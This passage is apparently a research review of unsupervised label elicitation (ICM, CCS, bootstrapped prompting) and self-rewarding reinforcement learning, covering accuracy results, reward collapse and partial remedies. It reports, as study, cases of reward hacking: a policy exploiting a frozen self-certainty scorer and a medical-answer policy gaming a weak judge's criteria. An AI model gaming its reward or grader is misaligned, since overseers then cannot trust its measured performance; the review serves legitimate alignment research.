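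ICM did better when human labels were scarce. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it beat training on 512 human labels by 6% for Sonnet and by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model. In the first version of the work, announced in the post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, an assistant built on Haiku beat its counterpart trained on human labels. With Sonnet, the two assistants tied. This may be because a stronger model can learn more from good human labels.

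### How much a simpler method recovers

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which parts of ICM account for its performance. They measured how much each method closes the accuracy gap between a base model with no examples and the same model with correct labels. If accuracy is 50% without examples, 70% with correct labels and 62% with a given method, that method closes 60% of the gap.

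Their simplest method, putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within one point of using correct labels. Such examples contain no information about which response is better, but they show the model the kind of question and the answer format. A low score without examples is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, and an easy baseline to beat.

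On GSM8K, however, accuracy stopped at about 61% with random labels and rose to about 68% with correct ones. The researchers narrowed this gap in two ways. *Bootstrapping* uses the model's predictions from one round as the labelled examples in the next. Enforcing consistency means that when two statements contradict each other, only the one the model is more confident in counts as true. Together, these methods recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting, and 91% to 99% when the researchers trained the model on the resulting labels.

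Wen and colleagues called mutual predictability the most important part of their score, but this simpler method never computes it. Bootstrapping still tends to make the labels predict one another, because it picks each new label in view of earlier ones, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. Even so, the simpler method's results suggest that the compute-heavy search adds little on these datasets.

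#### Larger datasets and a failed reproduction

The match with correct labels depended on the size of the training set. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 examples for each benchmark. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly ten points. Their label-free methods gained less, and most gained nothing or fell to between 50% and 55%. They did not run ICM at this size. They argue that a small training set mainly brings out what the model can already do, whereas a large one teaches it something new, and that labels the model generated itself are a poor source of new information.

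They also tried to reproduce ICM with the original code and settings. The accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have given good labels, but a developer needs correct labels to find the peak.

The search is also slow. At each step, the model has to predict every label collected so far, so labelling $n$ statements takes at least about $n^2/2$ predictions, or 33,000 for 256 statements and 2.1 million for 2,048. With a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end graphics processors, the search took hours to label 256 statements, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

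Two details of the original experiments, the prompt format and the accuracy without examples, also affect the comparison. The prompts ended in a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved results slightly when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labelled ones. On the gender task without examples, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy, compared with about 65% in the original experiments. The prompt may be part of the reason for the difference.

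On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the correct labels. It required any two answers to the same question to get the same label if both were true or both were false. If one answer was obviously false, the search could deduce that the question's other false answers were false too. The 90.9% result on TruthfulQA therefore relied partly on the correct labels. The rule for Alpaca doesn't reveal correct labels, since it only prevents a response from being both better and worse than another.

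### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, trace the success of methods like ICM to what the pretrained model already contains. They define the coherence of a labelling $L$ as the logarithm of its joint probability, which the model computes by predicting the labels one after another:

$$\log_2 P(L) = \sum_k \log_2 P\big(y_k\mid x_k,\,(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_{k-1},y_{k-1})\big)$$

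Their analysis assumes that a developer also has $N$ correct labels. Fitting only those could lead to a labelling that is wrong everywhere else, so the developer picks the one that maximises

$$\text{accuracy on the } N \text{ labels} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 P(L)+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. With 500 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.33 for a labelling with probability $2^{-50}$ and 0.64 for one with probability $2^{-200}$. The less coherent labelling would have to fit the known labels 31 percentage points better to win.

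Qiu and colleagues proved that, among penalties of this form, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the $P$ closest to the process that generates the correct labels. A pretrained model is the closest available because it has learned from the most data. The theorem requires some correct labels, and applying it without any depends on a conjecture. The guarantee also weakens as the model's predictions diverge from what the developer wants.

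#### Telling a concept from its reverse

The joint probability differs from ICM's score, which measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others. Suppose the model assigns 99% probability to "true" marking the more harmless option and 1% to all the labels being reversed. Given either convention, it predicts each label with 90% confidence.

In a long list, the model can infer the convention from the other labels, so it gives each label a probability of 90% whether the list follows the intended convention or the reversed one. Both lists then have the same mutual predictability, even though the intended one is 99 times as probable. For a large dataset, ICM's score may therefore fail to distinguish a preference from its reverse, an ambiguity that unlabelled data has in general.

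Building the list gradually protects ICM, because the model's initial expectation still matters while there are only a few labels. The meaning of the words also seems to influence real models more strongly than this calculation suggests. When Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA with labels that were all wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

#### A preference the model does not expect

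Wen and colleagues built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and that one always counted as better. The base model had to choose the better poem without any hint about the sun. With ICM's labels, accuracy was no better than chance.

The preference is not *salient*, meaning that the model does not readily connect it with the quality of poems, even though it is easy to state and a person could probably guess it from a few labelled pairs. Most individual tastes are not salient either, so ICM can at best find preferences common enough to appear in the training text under the name the developer uses.

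### When something else is more salient

In the poem task, ICM found nothing useful. It is more dangerous for a method to find a clear pattern that is not the intended one. Researchers knew of this risk from an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS doesn't use the model's answers. It takes the internal activations for a question followed by "Yes" and by "No", and trains a small classifier, or *probe*, to turn them into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. The loss for each question is

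$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one, and the second penalises low confidence. The hope was that few things other than truth would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimise both terms of the loss. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property, such as having an even number of letters, and 0 for the rest. Setting $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ makes both terms zero for every question. The property a probe learns therefore depends on what stands out in the activations.

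They tested this on film reviews by adding the word "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, at random. CCS and two similar methods recognised positive reviews well without the added words, but accuracy fell to 50% with them, and the probes often classified prompts by which word they contained. In a more natural version, the prompt mentioned that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of what the review said.

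In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues put the chance that CCS would not directly help to align AI systems above 95%, and the chance that the wider family of consistency methods would not at 70%. Wen and colleagues regard mutual predictability as the answer to this criticism, and ICM scored 68% on Alpaca, compared with 53% for CCS. But labels that all follow Alice's opinion also predict one another, so a higher score does not show that a method has found the right concept.

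#### A professor's opinion and a politician's party

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested newer methods against this problem: bootstrapped prompting, CCS, a probe along the direction in which the activations vary most, and a probe trained on labels from an easier task. They did not test ICM itself or train models on the resulting labels.

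In one experiment, a model had to pick which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. The prompt also said that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added extra punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy, and when they changed its tense, most stayed within two. A distraction therefore lowers accuracy more when it resembles something the model already associates with being right.

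Other distractions were already in the data. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could label statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact as factually correct or incorrect. Nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, although the prompt clearly specified accuracy. When the prompt specified sexual content in comments on news articles, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity at least as well as sexual content.

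In preference data, length, confident tone and agreement with the user are the obvious features that could be more salient than the right answer. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on benchmarks with no distraction known to be that salient, so their results do not show how ICM would perform with one.

### When nearly all the examples are alike

A developer who wants to detect malicious code may have thousands of harmless examples and almost no harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues simulated this imbalance with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They varied the share of safe sequences in the unlabelled training data and measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

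When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, no method that learned from this data scored above 0.75. The probe trained on an easier task didn't use this data, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of the difficulty for probes comes from subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" prompts from each "Yes" prompt, and likewise for "No", which keeps the word itself from dominating. Suppose a correct statement adds 1 to an activation and a wrong one subtracts 1. If half the "Yes" statements are correct, their average effect is zero and the subtraction loses nothing. If 90% are correct, the average is 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for correct statements and −1.8 for wrong ones. If all are correct, the subtraction removes the signal completely.

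The subtraction is at most part of the explanation. If it were all of it, training only on wrong statements would be just as harmful as training only on correct ones. On mathematics solutions, CCS and the other unsupervised probe did much worse when trained only on correct solutions than on a balanced set, but they did as well or better when trained only on wrong ones. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising.

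Preference pairs largely avoid the problem. Each pair produces two statements, "A is better" and "B is better", of which exactly one is true, so the data is balanced by construction. Data made of single responses marked good or bad, as in KTO, is not guaranteed to be balanced.

### Questions without a right answer

A good labelling method should be unsure about questions that depend on values people do not share. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They compared how widely each method's scores varied on the two kinds of statement:

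$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(\text{maths})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{all statements})}$$

Suppose the scores for mathematics are 4 or −4, equally often, and those for politics are 1 or −1. The relative confidence is then 94%. If the scores for politics are also 4 and −4, the relative confidence falls to 50%, which means the method's confidence is the same for both subjects.

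Every method without labels for this task stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. CCS had mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics. Canavan and colleagues report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post about the same work, that bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. A reward model trained on such labels would favour one political side as strongly as it favours correct mathematics solutions, even though no labeller had chosen that side.

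The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and the sharp difference between the two kinds of statement probably made CCS more likely to go wrong.

### Partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. The first combined many probes, in the hope that at least some tracked the right concept. In one version, each new probe counted positively if it agreed with the current group on more than half the examples, and negatively otherwise. The second added labels from an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, which might steer the probe towards truth.

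Neither method worked reliably. Groups of probes built from the main directions of variation in the activations classified PolitiFact statements by accuracy instead of political leaning, but still tracked toxicity in the news comments. Voting can fail because most probes may find the same distraction. Labels about numbers rule out only distractions that do not predict which number is larger.

The failures are hard to notice because these methods are meant for tasks where nobody has correct labels to test them against. A method that does well on school mathematics may still fail to detect an AI system breaking the law in a way people would miss. When pseudo-labelling starts from human labels, researchers can at least hold some of those labels back as a check.

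### Moral judgements and the values of groups

Since ICM depends on what a model has learned from text, it might suit widely discussed moral questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements by crowd workers, ICM's labels agreed with people at least 81% of the time for every model. Chat versions of the same models did worse.

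The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 improved from 65% to 86% accuracy on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which asked which of two outcomes was more pleasant. The utilitarian questions were the hardest for all four models. Unlike judging whether it is wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat, ranking two pleasant afternoons does not draw on a rule that many texts share.

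Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether the models affirmed the same human rights for 213 social groups. Base models made errors in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9% and ICM in 4.1%. This test favours ICM, because most of the statements repeat the same rights with a different group's name. ICM looks for labels that predict one another, so it tends to give such statements the same label, whether or not that label is right.

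The researchers also trained a reward model. They used ICM to label 4,000 examples, then trained an initial reward model on those examples to label about 195,000 more. The final reward model was 71% to 75% accurate, close to the one trained on human labels, and the policy trained against it won 71.7% of comparisons with the policy trained on human labels.

All this assumes one set of values for everyone. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer the views of particular groups. A base model predicted how people in a given country or party would answer survey questions, and the questions with these predicted answers served as examples in a chat model's prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B, the chat model predicted a country's most common answer to new questions 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples had correct answers.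 For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

Like Wen and colleagues, they compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The random errors lowered scores by about eight points on both surveys. For countries, this removed the whole benefit of having examples, so the labels have to form a recognisable set of views as well as be mostly right.

The averages include groups for which the method failed. Examples from ICM did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and made predictions for Brazil worse. On three of four datasets, the smallest model tested, with 7 billion parameters, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples.

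For each of the three countries with the worst results, Mahbub and colleagues added four correct labels, one for each separate run of the search. They chose the question on which ICM was least certain, fixed its answer and ran the search again.

| Accuracy with four added labels | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain questions | 76% | 61% | 70% |
| Random questions | 61% | 54% | 42% |

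Adding one label per run raised accuracy for Nigeria by more than thirty points. One label contains far too little information to describe a country's opinions, so the model must already have represented much of what it needed. The label probably ruled out a different coherent set of views that the search had settled on without it.

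## Agreement and confidence as the reward

A developer who uses Internal Coherence Maximization fixes the labels before training the final model. A model can instead produce its own reward throughout training, so the labels change as the policy does. The reward can come from agreement among the model's answers, its confidence in them, or its judgement of their quality.

### Majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without using the correct answers. The model writes many responses to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. If $a(y_i)$ is the final answer in response $y_i$ and $\hat a$ is the most common one, the reward is

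$$r(x,y_i) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a(y_i)=\hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reinforcement learning algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for the same question. It then makes responses that gave the most common answer more probable and the others less probable. The table shows three sets of eight responses to a question whose correct answer is 7.

| Final answers | Winner | Reward of 1 | Correct rewards |
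|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 12, 12, 9, 15 | 7 | The four 7s | 8 of 8 |
| 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 9, 15, 20 | 12 | The three 12s | 3 of 8 |
| 12, 12, 9, 15, 20, 31, 44, 50 | 12 | The two 12s | 6 of 8 |

When the vote is wrong, the winning answer wrongly gets a 1 and any correct answers wrongly get a 0. The other wrong answers correctly get a 0. If the model's mistakes are spread over many different answers, most rewards are therefore right even though the label is wrong.

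This happened when Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. At the start, the most common answer made up just 16.6% of the model's predictions. Only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. These last two figures imply that about 87% of the rewards were right even on questions with a wrong label.

The 92% reward accuracy overstates how good the signal is. The untrained model solved 12.9% of the problems, so a reward of zero for every response would have been about 87% accurate, and the model would have learned nothing from it. In the last row of the table, six of the eight rewards are right, but the two responses that training makes more probable are both wrong.

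Even so, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On every benchmark tested, the trained model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority vote over 64 responses, so training did more than teach the model to repeat its most common answer.

Part of the gain may come from memorised test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites evidence that the same model had seen MATH-500, another of the benchmarks. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random rewards raised the first model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama's gains from majority voting are harder to explain by memorisation, but they were smaller, with its score on AIME 2024 rising from 4.6% to 10.0%.

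### Confidence and other models' probabilities

A confidence reward needs only one response per question and no final answer to compare. A common version is the average log-probability of the response's tokens, which SSPO also uses to score responses. Another, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from a uniform distribution.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that small differences between reward formulas lead to different failures. Rewarding the probability of the whole response favours short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. At 90% per token, a five-token answer has a probability of 59% and a ten-token answer 35%. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but a model can then raise its average by repeating predictable text. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty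 and majority voting.

The probabilities can also come from another model, such as a frozen copy of the policy. The policy then cannot raise its reward by changing the scorer, but it can still learn to exploit a fixed one. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy exploited a frozen self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer updated along with the policy was not exploited in the 150 steps tested. In other studies, longer runs with an updated scorer collapsed.

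Several models can also vote together, with more weight given to models whose own answers agree with each other more often. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models used as judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

### Models that grade their own answers

Open-ended requests have no final answer to count, so a model can grade whole responses instead. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write several responses to each prompt and score them out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model repeated the process. Two rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, but the responses more than doubled in length. The first model had learned to grade from human rankings,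 so the method still needed labels to start.

*CREAM* (2024) adds a check on these labels. It ranks responses by implicit reward and compares the ranking with that of the previous round's model. If $C$ is the rate at which the two agree, the loss is

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

This is conservative DPO, with the flip rate estimated from disagreement between rounds. If the two models agree on 80% of rankings, each pair counts 80% in one direction and 20% in the other. The check makes training more conservative where the ranking is unstable, but it does not detect a bias both models share, such as a preference for long answers.

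### Why training for agreement leads to collapse

The average majority-vote reward for a question equals the share of responses that give the winning answer. It is highest when all the responses agree, whether or not they are right. He and colleagues worked out how fast this happens. If the winning answer has probability $p$ and the policy reaches the best solution for the current reward, the new probability is

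$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty towards the previous policy. The table applies this to the example with three 12s and two 7s, with $\beta=1$.

| Round | Gives 12 (the average reward) | Gives 7 (the accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 38% | 25% |
| 1 | 62% | 15% |
| 2 | 82% | 7% |
| 3 | 92% | 3% |

Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. On four problems that He and colleagues trained on separately, the winning answer's share rose from 7–15% to over 98% within 50 steps. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and so gets more votes in the next round.

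Training with a confidence reward can still correct a model's answers, but rarely its answer to the question being trained on. He and colleagues trained a model with this reward on 25 problems, one at a time. The model's most probable answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, training only made the model's original answer more probable.

With a large training set, the damage takes longer to appear. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers worked at least as well as training on the correct answers. Later, accuracy on test problems fell while the measured reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the study's majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, roughly one pass through the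 data.

Mistakes becoming less scattered also helps to explain this fall. In Zuo and colleagues' experiment, 92% of the rewards were right because scattered wrong answers lost the vote and correctly got 0. As the responses converge, this happens to fewer wrong answers. Once all the responses to a question agree, its rewards are either all right or all wrong.

### Which models collapse, and when

Two studies from 2026 show how much the result depends on what a model already knows. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained models on 1,024 problems, while He and colleagues used the set of about 17,000 problems.

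| Model | Subject | Result with majority voting | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics, science | Improved | Rahman and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Improved, then collapsed after 500 steps | Rahman and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fine-tuned on reasoning) | Mathematics | Over 80% of rewards stayed correct | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | Almost no correct rewards by step 200 | He and colleagues |
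| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | Collapsed by step 40 | He and colleagues |

In experiments by Rahman et al., only the models specialised in mathematics improved with majority voting as the reward, and rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. In experiments by He et al., the larger Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

Training on more problems also seems to make collapse more likely. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without otherwise changing much. This may explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small test sets, saw gains even with Llama.

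Tuning only delayed the collapse. With the most stable settings that He and colleagues found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. It collapsed sooner with more responses per vote, within 220 steps with 16 responses and within 180 with 32. Runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass.

A model can lose the ability to solve problems it used to solve occasionally, yet its average accuracy may not fall, because it becomes more reliable on others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% newly learned, although the average accuracy of single answers stayed flat or rose.

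Better preparation before reinforcement learning helps. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B could learn from majority votes after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, but not after fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning. Training it first on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gain.

### Giving split votes less weight

An obvious remedy is to trust the vote less when the responses disagree. According to *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), an earlier method, RESTRAIN, does this by spreading the label over several answers and penalising responses the model has little confidence in. The paper's own method accepts a winning answer only if it meets a strict threshold, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers.

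*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling more responses reduces the effect of chance on a majority vote but makes a mistaken majority look more certain. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. A vote among nine responses is wrong 27% of the time, and a vote among 101 is wrong only about 2% of the time. If the model is right just 40% of the time, the vote is wrong 73% of the time with nine responses and about 98% of the time with 101.

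Their method turns each vote into preference pairs for DPO, in which a response that gave the winning answer is preferred to one that did not. When a vote is split, the method puts more weight on pairs where the policy already ranks the preferred response higher, so an unreliable vote changes the policy less. The method matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But if the model reliably gives a wrong answer, the vote is not split, and the method does not limit its effect on the policy. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the wider group of methods that use no outside information delay collapse but cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

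### When wrong votes cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) offers an explanation of how a model can surpass its own majority vote when training seems only to strengthen the answers it already favours. Each training step combines the gradients of many questions into one update of shared parameters. With typical batches, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's responses to it. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless the errors on many questions push the parameters in the same direction.

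For $B$ gradients of typical length $s$ and average pairwise cosine $\bar\rho$, the length of their sum is

$$s\,\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\bar\rho\big)}$$

The sum of 256 gradients of length 1 has length 16 if they share no direction, and about 41 if their average cosine is 0.022. Wilson and colleagues measured that cosine for gradients based on correct answers, on questions where the model's majority was right. The errors caused by wrong votes had an average cosine of at most 0.0004 at the start of training, about the same as for random rewards. In a large batch, the correct signal therefore adds up much faster than the errors.

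They also compared the overall direction of training under different rewards, using the same Qwen3-1.7B responses. A cosine of 1 means that a reward moves the model in the same direction as training on correct answers, apart from sampling error.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct rewards with random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
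| Correct rewards, with more flips according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Separate reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |

As with preference labels, systematic errors in rewards do much more harm than random ones. Flipping the rewards of the longest correct and shortest wrong responses teaches the model to favour shorter responses on every question. A confidence reward has a similar effect because it favours the same style of response on every question.

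The account also explains how training can correct a model's answers to questions it wasn't trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

However, Wilson and colleagues measured the direction of single steps, and their main runs were short. After 20 steps, training on votes raised majority accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%. From one step to the next, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. This is compatible with the collapses He and colleagues saw after hundreds of steps, since errors that nearly cancel at first can still build up.

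### Buying a few correct answers

A developer can also break the cycle by paying for some correct answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first confirmed that wrong labels cause the collapse: performance stayed stable when they removed the questions on which the vote was wrong. They then asked which wrong labels are most worth correcting. Their measure is the distance between the training signals that the correct answer and the vote would produce:

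$$s_i = \big\|A_i-\tilde A_i\big\|_2$$

$A_i$ lists the rewards of all responses to question $i$ when they are scored against the correct answer, after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. $\tilde A_i$ is the same list when they are scored against the most common answer. In the eight-response table, the distance between the two lists is 0 when the most common answer is 7, which is correct. It is 4.8 when 12 is the most common answer and two responses are correct, and 2.8 when no response is correct. In the last case, obtaining the correct answer removes a false reward but gives the model no correct response to learn from.

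According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, labelling 20% of problems prevented collapse when those problems were targeted but not when they were chosen at random. In the original comparison, problems were targeted using the distance above, which requires knowing the correct answers in advance. Choosing problems by how the responses were distributed also led to collapse.

The practical version, CARE, has to rely on estimates from two small classifiers, which are trained on features such as the spread of answers and the lengths of responses. It keeps the votes predicted to be reliable, obtains correct answers for the questions with the largest predicted distance, and drops the rest. With correct answers for 20% of the questions, CARE consistently beat majority voting and came much closer to the performance of training on all the correct answers.

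Other outside checks work too. Gupta and Joshi report that accepting a majority answer only if a formal proof supported it gave almost the same average score as training on correct answers (35.40 against 35.56 in one case). Even an unreliable tool helped when used only to weight votes, but not when used to discard them.

### From checkable answers to preferences

Most of this evidence comes from questions with one short, correct answer. He et al. point out that many general tasks have no suitable way to count votes. Two good letters of apology can have almost no sentences in common, so a developer has to group responses by meaning or ask a model to judge them.

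A developer could have a model vote on which of two responses is better, but the vote would lose one of its main advantages, which is that scattered wrong answers correctly get a reward of 0 even when the majority is wrong. With only two possible verdicts, all the wrong votes agree, so if the majority prefers the worse response, every reward for that pair is wrong. If the majority were right on 37% of pairs, the rewards would be correct on only 37% of pairs, not 92%.

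Errors are also more likely to go in the same direction across prompts. A wrong answer to an arithmetic problem is usually specific to that problem, but a judge's bias toward long or flattering answers applies to every prompt. The reward model in Wilson and colleagues' comparison still reached a cosine of 0.98, but the comparison used mathematics, where correct answers limit the effect of such biases.

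Training a model on its own judgments is most promising where checking an answer is easier than finding one. He and colleagues trained models to write arithmetic expressions that reach a target number and to check their own solutions. Accuracy kept improving because a model can verify a sum it would have struggled to find, but it can't check a long essay or personal advice in the same way.

Studies of judges on open-ended tasks are less encouraging. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained on medical questions, where a model judged each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. This did not happen with a strong judge, but other judges that did not use the list still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had learned to meet criteria that left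 out much of what made an answer good.
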